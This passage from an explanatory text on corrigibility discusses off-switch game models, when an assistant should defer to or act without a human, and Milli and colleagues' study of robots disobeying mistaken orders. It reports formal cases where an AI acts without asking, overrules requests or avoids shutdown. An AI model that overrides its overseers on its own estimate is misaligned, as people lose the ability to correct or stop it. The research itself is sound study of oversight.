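Obeying shutdown requests also requires deciding whose requests count. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. According to the survey, building a corrigible agent that keeps ethical limits against misuse is an unsolved problem, and whose interests come first is partly a question of governance.

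### Private information and human error

Deference can also lead to worse outcomes when an assistant serves only one person. That person has no reason to mislead an assistant that shares their payoff, but the two may still know different things. In the file-deletion example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, they therefore do better if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

In a second version of the example, giving the human more information makes the assistant ask less often, so a better-informed human does not always fix this. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant's code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

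| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask. The human says yes on version 2.0 and no otherwise, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole version number, always asking gives an average payoff of 7/6. But the pair can raise the average to 4/3 if the assistant runs type A code immediately and asks only about type B. The human then knows that any question is about type B code, and can say no on 1.0 and yes on 1.1 and 2.0.

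The paper proves that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate all of it. Limited communication may not be enough, and letting the assistant communicate slightly more can even make it defer less. Full communication works because both players want the same outcome and can believe each other. Three people with competing wishes could also tell the assistant everything, but it would have no reason to believe the numbers they report.

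The authors also ask why anyone should worry about an assistant that avoids shutdown only when this maximises the human's payoff. They answer that the model's payoff may leave out part of what people want, in which case a plan that is optimal in the model may not be good for them. S also leaves out anything Ana, Ben and Chloe care about besides their own gains, such as fairness.

Human error weakens deference in another way. Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact limit for a person who allows an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the assistant's belief about u is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it should defer as long as

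|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

Suppose a single overseer knew S and wanted only what was best for the group. With a mean of 1 per person, S has mean 3 and variance 3, so the assistant should defer if β is at most 0.5. When β is 0.5, the overseer would wrongly stop an action worth 1 to the group about 12% of the time, and the value of deferring would be exactly zero. Deferring to a majority of three people who never misjudge their own interests is slightly worse, because it leaves the group 0.009 worse off.

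*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of the conflict between obeying a person and maximising what that person values. It models a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, and may then disobey. If the robot's model of the person is correct, always obeying is the best policy only when the person is perfectly rational. When the person is not, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns more, it eventually follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

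Errors in the robot's model can reverse this advantage. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did much less harm. The researchers suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of what the person wants. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

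The person in their model makes mistakes but never lies, so the test wouldn't detect a strategic request. The warning about missing features still applies to a shared assistant. If the assistant's model of the file move leaves out corrupted files, it can only interpret Chloe's honest request as dislike, error or manipulation, and it will overrule her too readily.
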